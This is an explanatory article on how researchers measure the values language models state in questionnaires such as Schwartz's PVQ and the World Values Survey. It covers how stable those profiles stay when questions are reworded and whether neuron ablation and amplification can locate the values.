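# Values that language models state in questionnaires: stability under rewording and location in neurons

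## What value questionnaires measure and what a neuron is in a language model

A value questionnaire is a psychological test that asks people what matters to them and scores their answers on a fixed set of values, such as security or benevolence. Psychologists and survey organisations developed these tests for people, but researchers have recently also given them to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or word fragment). The model receives the questions as text and answers each with a number, and the researcher scores the answers as if a person had given them. The resulting list of scores, one for each value, is the model's value profile. The values a model reports this way are its stated values, which may differ from the values that its other text or its choices suggest.

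Two claims about such profiles have drawn attention. The first is that a profile stays the same when a researcher rewords the questions. The second is that a model's values sit in a small set of neurons, which a researcher could find and switch off. The first claim is about measurement, and psychologists have long tested similar claims in people. Researchers have examined the second almost entirely in open-weight models of modest size, whose internal numbers anyone can download and alter. Many of these researchers scored moral dilemmas or free text instead of questionnaire answers.

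### Schwartz's ten values

Researchers most often adapt the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) for language models. It is based on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023), a chapter written in 2003 for the European Social Survey, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Honesty is a value because it can matter at work, in sport and among friends, whereas an opinion about one policy is an attitude. In this theory, a value's importance is always relative to that of other values. For example, going to church may express tradition, conformity and security but conflict with hedonism and stimulation, and the trade-off between these values guides the decision to go.

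Schwartz derived ten basic values from three requirements of human life: bodily needs, coordination with other people, and the survival of groups.

| Value | Goal | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between self-enhancement and openness to change |
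| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Universalism | Tolerance and welfare for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of actions that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
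| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |

The ten values form a circle in the order of the table, which closes with security next to power. Neighbours on the circle have compatible motives. A person who seeks success can usually seek status by the same actions, so achievement sits beside power. Values on opposite sides conflict. Pursuing personal success, for example, tends to get in the way of helping others. Among the four higher-order groups, self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence, and openness to change opposes conservation. Schwartz reports that samples from 67 countries reproduce this basic structure, although people differ a great deal in which values they rank highest.

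In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues divided the same circle into 19 narrower values, splitting benevolence, for example, into caring and dependability. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) treats the circle as a continuum that researchers may divide into as many or as few values as a study requires. The boundaries of what a "benevolence score" measures are therefore somewhat arbitrary, and a search for "benevolence neurons" relies on the same boundaries.

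The circle also complicates the idea of specificity, meaning how far an intervention changes one value and leaves the rest alone. If a person's concern for power rises, the theory predicts that universalism will fall in relative importance and that achievement will tend to rise. An intervention that changed a model's power score and left the other nine scores unchanged would look precise, but it would break the pattern found in people. If the opposing values moved as well, we could not tell from the scores alone whether the intervention was imprecise or had changed something that resembles a human value system.

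### The questionnaires

Each item in the PVQ is a short portrait of a person, such as "It is important to her to have a good time" for hedonism. Respondents rate how much the person is like them on a six-step scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The portraits do not identify values as the topic. Schwartz designed them so that people with little schooling, who might struggle to rate an abstract noun such as "equality", could still recognise a person who resembles them. He asked respondents to compare the portrait to themselves, rather than themselves to the portrait, so that they would focus on the few traits it describes instead of thinking of everything they know about themselves.

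Three versions appear in work on language models. The table gives the properties Schwartz reports for them in human samples. Alpha is a standard measure of how closely the items for one value agree with each other across respondents. Its maximum is 1.

| | PVQ-21 | PVQ-40 | PVQ-RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 21 | 40 | 57 |
| Sentences per portrait | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Values it can score | 10 | 10 | 10 or 19 |
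| Average alpha, ten values | .57 | .64 | .77 |
| Samples in which all ten values separated | 79% | 44% | 80% |

The last row makes the PVQ-21 look better than it should, because its samples all had more than 1,000 respondents from relatively developed countries, while most samples for the other two had 150 to 300. Its low alpha is more informative. GESIS, a German social science institute that documents the scale, lists three items for universalism and only two for each of the other nine values. The 57-item version has three items for each of its 19 values. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) found that this version measured 15 of the values reliably in the vast majority of groups, among 53,472 respondents. Some of these scores are therefore noisy even when people answer the original wording.

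The World Values Survey (WVS) is an international programme of interviews that began in 1981 and has reached more than 120 countries, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)* page. Between 2017 and 2022, over 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions were interviewed for its seventh wave and the related European study, according to the European Values Study, so researchers can compare a model's answers with those of whole populations. Its questions include how important family is in the respondent's life (four steps, from very important to not at all important), whether most people can be trusted (two options), and how satisfied the respondent is with life as a whole (ten steps). Respondents also say whether they agree with statements about women in politics, work or immigration. Schwartz objects to inferring values from agreement with such statements, because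 several values may lie behind one opinion. A WVS result for a model is therefore best read as a set of attitudes. The survey also has no built-in circle of values, like Schwartz's, against which to check the result.

Survey researchers treat the wording of an item as part of the instrument. The WVS tells its interviewers to read every question exactly as written. The European Social Survey used the PVQ-21 in its first eleven rounds, then adopted a new scale of 20 shorter, gender-neutral items from round 12 (2025–26). In *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) warn that researchers cannot compare scores from the two scales directly, though they expect the relative importance of the values to remain largely stable. The revision also changed content, replacing the old self-direction item about being creative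 with one about developing one's own opinions. A strict rewording keeps the meaning, so researchers who test stability have to justify their judgement that each change does so.

### From an item to a profile

In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave the 57-item PVQ-RR to six models, among them GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. The prompt, which is the text the model receives, contained instructions to rate the model's likeness to each person from 1 (no resemblance) to 6 (very strong resemblance) without explanation, followed by all 57 portraits. Half of the runs used the male version of the portraits and half used the female version. The researchers repeated the procedure at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. Temperature is a parameter that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At 0 the model always or nearly always picks the most probable token, while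 at 0.7 repeated runs can differ.

The researcher then converts the model's answer into a score. The simplest way is to use the digit the model writes. If the model's probabilities are available, the researcher can calculate a finer-grained score by averaging the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if a model gives 60% to "5" and 40% to "6", its expected answer is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.4. If the answer has no usable number, such as a refusal, the researcher records a missing value or asks again.

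The European Social Survey codes "very much like me" as 1, so its users subtract each answer from 7 to make higher numbers mean that a value is more important. Rozen and colleagues code that answer as 6, so they don't need this step. The score for a value is the average over its items. On the PVQ-21, a model that answers 6, 5 and 6 to the portraits about equality, listening to people who are different, and nature has a universalism score of 5.67. Changing one answer by one point changes the score by half a point for a value with two items and by a third of a point for a value with three.

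### Why researchers centre the scores

Some people rate almost everything as important, while others stay near the middle of the scale. Every portrait in the PVQ-21 describes somebody who holds the value in question, so a general tendency to agree raises all ten scores. Researchers usually correct for this by subtracting the respondent's mean over all items from each value score. The centred score shows how important a value is compared with the respondent's other values, and according to the theory, this relative importance guides behaviour.

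A made-up example with three values, each with the same number of items, shows what this does.

| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Power | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, raw | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Model A, centred | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Model B, raw | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Model B, centred | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Model A with benevolence lowered, raw | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Model A with benevolence lowered, centred | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

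Models A and B answer every item differently but have identical centred profiles. If A and B were the same model under two wordings, a study could correctly report perfect stability using centred scores or a two-point shift on every item using raw scores.

In the last two rows, only the benevolence answers changed, but the centred scores for self-direction and power each rose by a full point. Centred scores have to balance around zero, so a fall in one value's score raises others. In an experiment on neurons, a researcher who looks only at centred scores could conclude that an intervention on benevolence had also strengthened power, even though the model's answers about power had not changed.

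Centring has critics in psychology too. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that a person's mean rating can carry meaning, because somebody who rates most values highly may be more guided by values in general, and centring removes that information. Centring also changes what a correlation means. In a meta-analysis they cite, the correlation between the value of power and the personality trait of agreeableness was −.57 in centred data and −.25 in raw data. For a language model, nobody knows in advance whether a high mean reflects anything beyond a tendency to agree with items, so studies of models do best to report both raw and centred scores.

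### Neurons in the feed-forward layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a long list of numbers), called the residual stream, for each token of the text it is processing. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, so at any depth the residual stream is the starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part (also called the MLP), which works on one position at a time.

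The neurons are the intermediate units of the feed-forward part. Leaving aside a constant term that some models include, its output is a sum:

FFN(x) = a₁(x)·w₁ + a₂(x)·w₂ + … + a_N(x)·w_N

Here x is the residual stream entering the feed-forward part, usually after rescaling, and N is the number of neurons in the layer. The activation aᵢ(x) is a number measuring how strongly neuron i responds to x. In the basic design, the neuron compares x with an input pattern learned in training and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. Many recent models multiply two such comparisons. The output direction wᵢ is a fixed vector, also learned in training, so a neuron can only add more or less of that direction to the residual stream. The idea that neurons store knowledge came from research on factual recall.

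Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers. A neuron with output direction (0.5, −1) and activation 2 would add (1, −2) to it. Ablation switches the neuron off by fixing its activation. If the activation is set to zero, the neuron adds nothing. If it is set to its average over ordinary text, say 1.5, the neuron adds (0.75, −1.5) whatever the input is, so it no longer carries information about the input. Amplification multiplies the activation by a factor above one. With a factor of three, the neuron adds (3, −6). The choice between zero and the average can affect the result. If a neuron is always active, setting it to zero may make the later layers fail, because they receive a vector unlike any they received in training.

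Researchers must first choose which neurons to alter, a step known as localisation. Some methods compare activations on text that expresses a value with activations on text that does not, and select the neurons with the largest difference. Others select neurons whose output directions make words associated with the value more likely. A third approach is to estimate how much the answer would change if each neuron changed. These methods may select different neurons. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama model that Rozen and colleagues tested, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or about 459,000 in total. With so many candidates, a search will always find some that differ between two sets of text. Careful researchers therefore repeat the intervention on an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, ideally from the same layers and with similar activity.

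### Stability, validity and storage

Research on stated values conflates three questions that need different evidence. The first is stability, or whether a model gives the same value profile when the questionnaire is reworded. The second is validity, or whether the profile measures a value that also shows elsewhere, such as in the model's advice. The third is storage, or whether identifiable neurons store the value.

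Measuring stability under rewording requires knowing how much a model's answers vary when the wording stays the same. If its benevolence score varies by 0.3 between two runs of the same wording at a temperature above zero, a difference of 0.3 between two wordings is no evidence that the wording matters. If the same wording returns the same answers every time, as it nearly does at temperature zero, even a small difference between wordings is an effect of the wording, though perhaps an unimportant one.

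A stable profile can still be meaningless. For example, a model that answered 4 to every item under every wording would be perfectly consistent, but its centred profile would be all zeros. In people, the case for validity rests on links between questionnaire scores and conduct. Schwartz cites studies of voting, consumer purchases, the choice of a university subject, and cooperation. Those studies were of people, so they don't show that a language model's scores are linked to its conduct. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, call the underlying problem construct equivalence, the question of whether a notion such as values means the same for a model as for a human. They use "construct" to mean a systematic pattern in a model's responses, without claiming that a psychological state lies behind it. Under that definition, validity is still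 an empirical question, because a pattern in questionnaire answers may not extend to the model's other output.

A stable value profile does not imply that a small set of neurons produces it. The computation behind even a very stable profile could be spread over hundreds of thousands of neurons, while a profile that changes with every rewording could depend on a handful, for instance ones that respond to a particular phrase in the instructions.

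### Necessity and sufficiency

Experiments on neurons usually aim to show that a set of neurons is necessary or sufficient for an effect. The set is necessary if removing it abolishes the effect, which researchers test by ablation. It is sufficient if activating it produces the effect, which they usually test by amplification. In practice, these interventions have partial effects, and researchers report how far a score moved.

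Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) ran a necessity test in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. Like some other papers, theirs uses "value neuron" for a neuron that encodes expected reward, here the chance that the model will reach a correct answer, rather than a value such as benevolence or power. Their "neurons" are also single coordinates of the model's hidden state, not units of the feed-forward layer. In a model with 7 billion parameters, they set the top 1% of these coordinates to zero, one layer at a time. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% over four layers, while zeroing a random 1% left it at 74.6%. Zeroing the selected coordinates in one of those layers changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall by less than four percentage points.

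Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, even though the effect is large and the control is sensible. The selected coordinates may overlap with ones that have large activations for unrelated reasons. In one layer, damaging coordinates chosen by a general-purpose measure of importance also lowered accuracy, to 48.2%. The random control shows that not just any damage of this size has this effect, but it doesn't rule out that the selected coordinates matter for many things at once.

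The same difficulty is greater with questionnaires, because answering an item takes several steps. The model must parse the portrait, relate it to "you", keep track of which end of the scale is high and produce a digit. Ablating neurons involved in any of these steps could flatten a benevolence score without affecting anything specific to benevolence. A null result is also ambiguous, since other neurons may carry the same information and compensate for the loss.

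Amplification has a similar weakness. Amplifying neurons that simply raise the probability of the digit 6 would raise every score, including benevolence. This would be visible in the raw profile but largely hidden in the centred one. Strong amplification can also push the residual stream far beyond its normal range, and a neuron that can force an answer under those conditions may contribute little to the answer the model ordinarily gives. Passing both tests does not show that a neuron stores a value. A neuron that passes on a signal computed in earlier layers would be necessary, because the signal is lost without it, and sufficient, because activating it imitates the signal, even though the model's answer is determined in those earlier layers.

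## Experiments that reword the questions

Researchers test whether a value profile is stable by giving a model the same questionnaire in two or more wordings and comparing the answers. The result can depend heavily on how they measure agreement. In the following invented example, a model answers ten items, four on benevolence and six on universalism, first in the original wording and then in a new one.

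| | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence answers | 5, 5, 6, 5 | 5, 4, 5, 5 |
| Benevolence score | 5.25 | 4.75 |
| Universalism answers | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Universalism score | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Higher value | Benevolence | Universalism |

Eight of the ten answers agree and the other two move by one point on the six-step scale, but the two values swap rank. If the researcher centres the scores, universalism rises from −0.10 to +0.10, although none of its answers changed.

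### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of items that get the same answer under both wordings, which is 80% here. It is easy to interpret, but it treats a move from 5 to 4 the same as a move from 6 to 1. For more than two wordings, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, use a consistency ratio, the share of wordings that produce an item's most common answer. An item that gets a 5 under seven wordings and a 4 under three has a ratio of 0.7. The ratio never reaches zero, and with four possible answers and many wordings, its minimum is about 0.25.

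Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, 18 of the 20 answers are 5, one is 4 and one is 6. Two answers drawn at random from this mix match with probability 0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.815. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.815) / (1 − 0.815) = −0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The model's tendency to answer 5 is enough to explain the 80% agreement. Kappa tends to be low whenever a model gives nearly the same answer to every question, so it is hard to interpret without the raw agreement.

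If a model's answers vary between runs, or if its probabilities are available, researchers can compare whole distributions of answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence sums p·log(p/q) over the possible answers, where p and q are an answer's probabilities under the two wordings. It is zero only if the distributions are identical. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetrical variant that averages the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 to 1. If a model gives 60% to "5" and 40% to "6" under one wording, and the reverse under the other, its most likely answer changes but the divergence is only 0.03. If the model instead gives 100% to "5" under one wording and 100% to "6" under the other, the divergence is 1.

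Another approach is to average each item's answers over several runs and correlate these item means between the two wordings. A high correlation means that the model endorsed the same items most strongly under both wordings. However, the correlation would not detect a uniform shift, since it would still be 1 if every answer rose by one point. In the ten-item example it is only 0.11, because the answers barely differ from each other.

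The rank order of the values is closest to how researchers use a profile, since Schwartz's theory concerns relative importance. But ranks change easily when scores are close. A one-point change on one benevolence item could close the original gap of 0.25 between benevolence and universalism, so a change of rank means little without the size of the gap.

### The baseline from repeated answers

All these measures need a baseline from repeating the same prompt. For exact agreement, this baseline can be low. A model that answers "5" 60% of the time and "6" 40% of the time gives the same answer in only 52% of pairs of runs (0.6² + 0.4²).

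Researchers build this baseline in different ways. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark of survey respondents simulated by language models, contains two runs of every combination of model, prompt format, respondent and question. The two runs differ only through random sampling, so differences between their answers give an estimate of the noise. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) repeated each question ten times and reported a flip rate, the share of questions on which the answer changed at least once. This measure is strict. A model that gave its most common answer to each question 90% of the time would still have a flip rate of about 65%, because it would give the same answer all ten times on only about 35% of questions.

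Other researchers set the temperature to zero, which removes nearly all of this variation but records only the most likely answer. If a rewording lowers the probability of "agree" from 51% to 49%, the recorded answer flips, although the probabilities have hardly changed.

### Why two studies from 2024 disagree

Two studies published in 2024 came to nearly opposite conclusions about paraphrases. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and a weighted sum of their answers places them on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). The test measures political opinions rather than Schwartz's values.

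The researchers left the propositions unchanged and reworded the question in front of them in ten ways, for example by replacing "opinion" with "view" in "What is your opinion on the following proposition". They ran these templates at temperature zero on Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, the two models that had given the most valid answers in an earlier experiment. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the map under every template but moved a long way within it. Changing the question from Mistral's "perspective" on the propositions to how it "perceives" them moved its coordinates from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5). For each model, the two most extreme templates were farther apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own map for 2020. Across the templates, Mistral contradicted itself on 14 of the 62 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23. When asked for its "thoughts", for example, GPT-3.5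 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral, but it disagreed when asked for its "view".

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found models to be relatively consistent. They used GPT-4 to generate over 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, counting translations, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They then compared answers across paraphrases of one question, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and languages. Large models, including GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, were at least as consistent as the study's 165 human participants. Models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

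Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured consistency. Röttger and colleagues counted a proposition as contradictory if any of the ten templates produced an opposing answer, so their count grows with the number of templates. If each template had an independent 4% chance of producing an opposing answer, about a third of the propositions would show at least one. The actual contradictions were concentrated on some of the propositions, but this example shows that 23 contradictory propositions out of 62 are compatible with high agreement between any two templates. Moore and colleagues averaged a variant of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays low if most answers stay the same.

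They also calculated the divergence from the probabilities that the models gave to the answer options. A model that moves from 60% to 40% support between paraphrases changes its most likely answer but hardly changes its score. Human participants gave single answers, so every change of mind counted in full, and the comparison therefore favours the models. A model that gave each option 50% on every question would be perfectly consistent on this measure without having any opinions. This may help explain why base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, were more consistent than the fine-tuned models made from them.

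The questions and models also differed. Röttger and colleagues put contested political propositions to two fairly weak models, while Moore and colleagues included uncontroversial topics and larger models. For a model's overall profile, where the rewording occurs may matter most. A phrase placed before all 62 propositions can shift many answers in the same direction, and these small shifts add up in the total score. If a researcher rewords each question separately, the effects can partly cancel out.

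Both sets of results can therefore be right. A model may keep most of its answers when the questions are paraphrased, while its total score changes enough to alter what a researcher would conclude about it.

### Rewording World Values Survey questions

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, reworded 62 questions from the World Values Survey and put each version to nine models 25 times, for 167,400 answers in total. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote one full paraphrase of each question and one version with five words replaced by synonyms, and the researchers checked these by hand. They also introduced typing errors and changed the answer options. A question counted as "fully robust" if its 25 answers had exactly the same distribution as under the original wording (a KL divergence of zero).

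The table gives the percentage of questions that met this standard. The last column shows the entropy of the answers to the original ten-step questions. Entropy is zero if all 25 answers are the same and rises as they spread out.

| Model | Synonyms | Paraphrase | Reversed options | Paraphrase and reversed options | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58 | 66 | 50 | 44 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60 | 55 | 69 | 24 | 0.00 |
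| Mistral 7B | 71 | 53 | 68 | 45 | 0.00 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 71 | 53 | 53 | 48 | 0.00 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 65 | 29 | 47 | 29 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55 | 44 | 32 | 40 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 16 | 8 | 10 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.40 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.94 |

Rupprecht and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more robust. But requiring an identical distribution penalizes models whose answers vary. A model that answers "5" 60% of the time and "6" 40% of the time would produce the same counts in two batches of 25 only about 12% of the time, even with no change of wording. The three smaller Llama models' answers vary a great deal under a single wording, so their low figures in the table reflect both randomness and sensitivity to wording. Separating the two would require a second batch of answers to the original questions.

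The evidence is clearer for models that nearly always give the same answer when a question is repeated. For each wording of a ten-step question, original or altered, Mistral, Phi and Yi gave the same answer in all 25 runs. Yet across all 62 questions, only 53%, 53% and 29% of their answer distributions, respectively, stayed the same after a paraphrase. The wording itself therefore affects these models' answers, but the measure doesn't show by how much, since it counts a move from 7 to 8 on a ten-step scale the same as a move from 1 to 10.

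Typing errors had effects of a similar size. When the researchers replaced letters at random, the share of unchanged questions was 58% for Mistral and 50% for both Phi and Yi. For Llama 3.3 70B it was 52%, lower than the 66% for a paraphrase. A misspelt question has the same meaning as the original, and survey researchers generally find that such errors don't affect people's answers. Some of the effect of paraphrasing therefore seems to come from changing the text at all, rather than from altering its meaning.

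### Rewording the portraits

Du and colleagues come closest to testing a value profile in Schwartz's sense, because they used the PVQ-40. They tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used Llama 3 70B to write five paraphrases of each item, and the four models answered every version ten times. They also asked the models for a reason and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

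| Model | Flip rate, original items | Flip rate, paraphrased items |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52.5% | 48.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0% |

The flip rate compares answers within one wording, so similar rates in the two columns show only that the models answer paraphrased items about as inconsistently as the original ones. GLM4-9B changed its answer at least once on every item, original or paraphrased. If a researcher gave this model the questionnaire once in each wording, much of the difference between the two profiles could be noise.

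Du and colleagues compared wordings by calculating a retention rate, the share of answers to altered items that match the model's most common answer to the original. Mistral never changed an answer when the same wording was repeated, but it kept only 20.51% of its original answers after minor changes to the prompt. A model choosing at random from six options would match about 17% of the time. Du and colleagues do not attribute this figure to paraphrases alone, because their changes also included misspellings and altered answer options. Still, a researcher who ran the original PVQ-40 ten times on Mistral would find no variation and might wrongly conclude that its profile was stable.

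Rupprecht and colleagues tested the same version of Mistral and found that 53% of its answer distributions remained stable when the questions were paraphrased. The gap between the studies could come from the questionnaire, the paraphrases, the request for a reason, or the mixture of changes behind the lower figure. The gap is at least a reason not to treat stability as a fixed property of a model.

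The models' confidence was a poor guide to which items were unstable. Its correlation with consistency on the PVQ-40 was 0.28 for GLM4-9B, −0.03 for Qwen and −0.36 for Llama, and could not be computed for Mistral because there was no variation. Du and colleagues report single answers rather than the order of the ten values under each wording. This matters because, as the rank-swap example shows, a few changed answers can reorder close values, while many changes can leave the order intact if they cancel out or affect all values equally.

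### Rewording the instruction

Kamal and colleagues compared factual questions from three multiple-choice knowledge tests with questions about opinions and values from the Political Compass Test, the World Values Survey and ValueBench, a collection of psychological questionnaires adapted for language models. They tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families at temperature zero. Averaged over all types of change, the consistency ratio was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinion questions.

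| Change | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Spelling errors | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Different answer labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Different layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Different order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 |

In this study, "paraphrase" means a rewritten instruction, not a rewritten item, so the ratio of 0.888 is little evidence of how answers would change if the portraits in the PVQ were reworded. The ratio is fairly high, but about one answer in nine still differed from the most common one, and such changes can move a total score if they lean in one direction. This could reconcile the ratio with the large shifts that Röttger and colleagues found after changing a similar part of the prompt.

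Comparing opinion questions with factual ones helps separate a general sensitivity to prompts from an effect particular to opinions. The gap between the two kinds of question is only 0.005 for near-synonyms, but 0.050 for paraphrased instructions. Kamal and colleagues suggest that a factual question has a correct answer that keeps the model's response stable, whereas the model may take the wording of an opinion question as a cue about how to respond. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. Models may also be less certain about opinion questions, so that a smaller shift in probabilities is enough to change the most likely answer.

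### The order of the answers

Reordering the answer options often affects the result more than paraphrasing the question does. A researcher who does both at once can't tell which change affected the responses. All nine models that Rupprecht and colleagues tested chose an option more often when it came last instead of first, and Llama 3.1 8B chose it more than 20 times as often. Survey researchers have observed a similar recency effect in people who hear the options read aloud, while people who read them tend to favour the early ones.

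Paraphrasing a question and reversing its answer options can also reinforce each other's effects. Gemini 1.5 Pro reproduced its original distribution on 55% of questions after a paraphrase, on 69% after the options were reversed, and on only 24% after both changes. If the effects were independent, the last figure would be about 38%.

Du and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on 1,613 everyday scenarios, rather than questionnaire items, and found that it strongly preferred one option position. In each scenario, the model chose between two values and between two corresponding actions. When the researchers swapped the contents of the options, the model kept only 33% of its value choices and 36% of its action choices. Random choices would match about half the time, so these low rates mean that the model often stayed with the same position, mostly the second, and thereby reversed its choice. When only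 the labels changed, it kept about 87% of its choices.

Shuffling the options also had the largest effect of all the changes Kamal and colleagues made, with a consistency ratio of 0.328 for opinion questions. This figure may overstate the effect. The ratio for factual questions, 0.485, is surprisingly low, because a model that knows the answer should pick it wherever it appears. Kamal and colleagues say that they translated new labels back to their original meanings, and that after shuffling the options they tracked the correct answer "when one exists". Opinion questions have no correct answer, so it is unclear whether the researchers matched shuffled answers by content or by letter. If they matched by letter, a model that always chose the same content would look inconsistent.

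### Stable answers and unstable scores

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, provide the best evidence that the total can change a lot even when agreement between items is high. They gave five models the Political Compass Test in English, Spanish and French, four times each, at a temperature of 0.5. They sent each proposition in a separate call so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

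Translating each questionnaire into German and back by machine changed the wording of 53 of the 62 English propositions, 57 of the Spanish and 59 of the French. With all models pooled, item means under the original and reworded versions correlated at 0.920 in English, 0.927 in Spanish and 0.944 in French. For individual models the correlations ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, and the lowest in each language was for GPT-3.5, the oldest model.

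By this measure the answers look stable, but the economic scores do not. In English, the scores of four of the five models moved to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 units. Under the original wording, the most and least left-wing of the five were only 1.4 units apart. These shifts also exceed the ordinary variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.25 to 0.7 for the English economic score. The economic score is the sum of the contributions of 18 propositions, divided by 8, plus a constant. If rewording shifted each contribution by half a point in the same direction, the score would move by more than one unit.

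The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a model's position depends on the language. The table shows the economic score in Spanish and French minus the score in English, before and after rewording. A positive number means that the model appears further to the right than it does in English.

| Model | Spanish, original | Spanish, reworded | French, original | French, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
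| GPT-3.5 | +2.13 | −0.03 | +4.78 | +2.59 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −1.91 | −0.94 | −2.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | −1.03 | −1.72 | −3.06 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.00 | −1.47 | +0.31 | −0.50 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.56 | −1.31 | −1.53 |

GPT-3.5's large shift in Spanish disappeared. Qwen, which had shown no difference between Spanish and English, now showed a clear one, and its small shift in French reversed direction. Other results remained, such as GPT-3.5's rightward shift in French.

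Nine of the ten differences moved to the left after rewording, which suggests a common cause. Every difference in the table is measured from the English score, and that score moved to the right for most models. Another experiment in the same study supports this reading. When the researchers replaced the official Spanish and French questionnaires with independent machine translations but kept the original English one, 12 of the 13 differences that had been robust to the choice of items kept their direction and remained robust. A modest rewording of the English questionnaire therefore seems to have changed the conclusions about two other languages.

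The researchers collected the answers to the original and reworded questionnaires in separate sessions, and providers may have changed their models between them, so the researchers do not interpret the differences as effects of wording alone. The nine English propositions that were unchanged after translation into German and back could serve as a check, because any difference in the answers to those must come from the session or from chance.

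A similar problem could affect a value profile. Suppose a researcher rewords the PVQ, finds a correlation of 0.92 between the original and reworded item means, and concludes that the profile is stable. That is probably correct if the remaining differences are scattered over all ten values, but if they are concentrated on the few items for one value, that value's score could change considerably. The PVQ-21 has only two items for most values, so averaging would do little to reduce the change.

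### Whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning

All these results rest on the assumption that rewording a question preserves its meaning. If the meaning changes, a different answer may be reasonable. For example, one PVQ-40 portrait begins "It is very important to him that his country be safe." A paraphrase that drops "very" describes someone less concerned about security. A respondent with a moderate concern for security might resemble that person more and raise their answer from 4 to 5, while a respondent with a strong concern might lower theirs, and both would be answering consistently.

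Negating an item changes the expected answer. A respondent who rates "It is important to her to be rich" as 6 should give a low rating to "It is not important to her to be rich". Researchers therefore have to reverse the scale for the negated item before comparing the two. Even then, people's answers may not mirror each other exactly, since someone who is indifferent to wealth may feel unlike both portraits. Röttger and colleagues describe an earlier test in which GPT-3.5 appeared substantially more centrist on a negated version of the Political Compass Test. A tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content could produce this result, because agreeing with both a proposition and its negation moves the score towards the middle.

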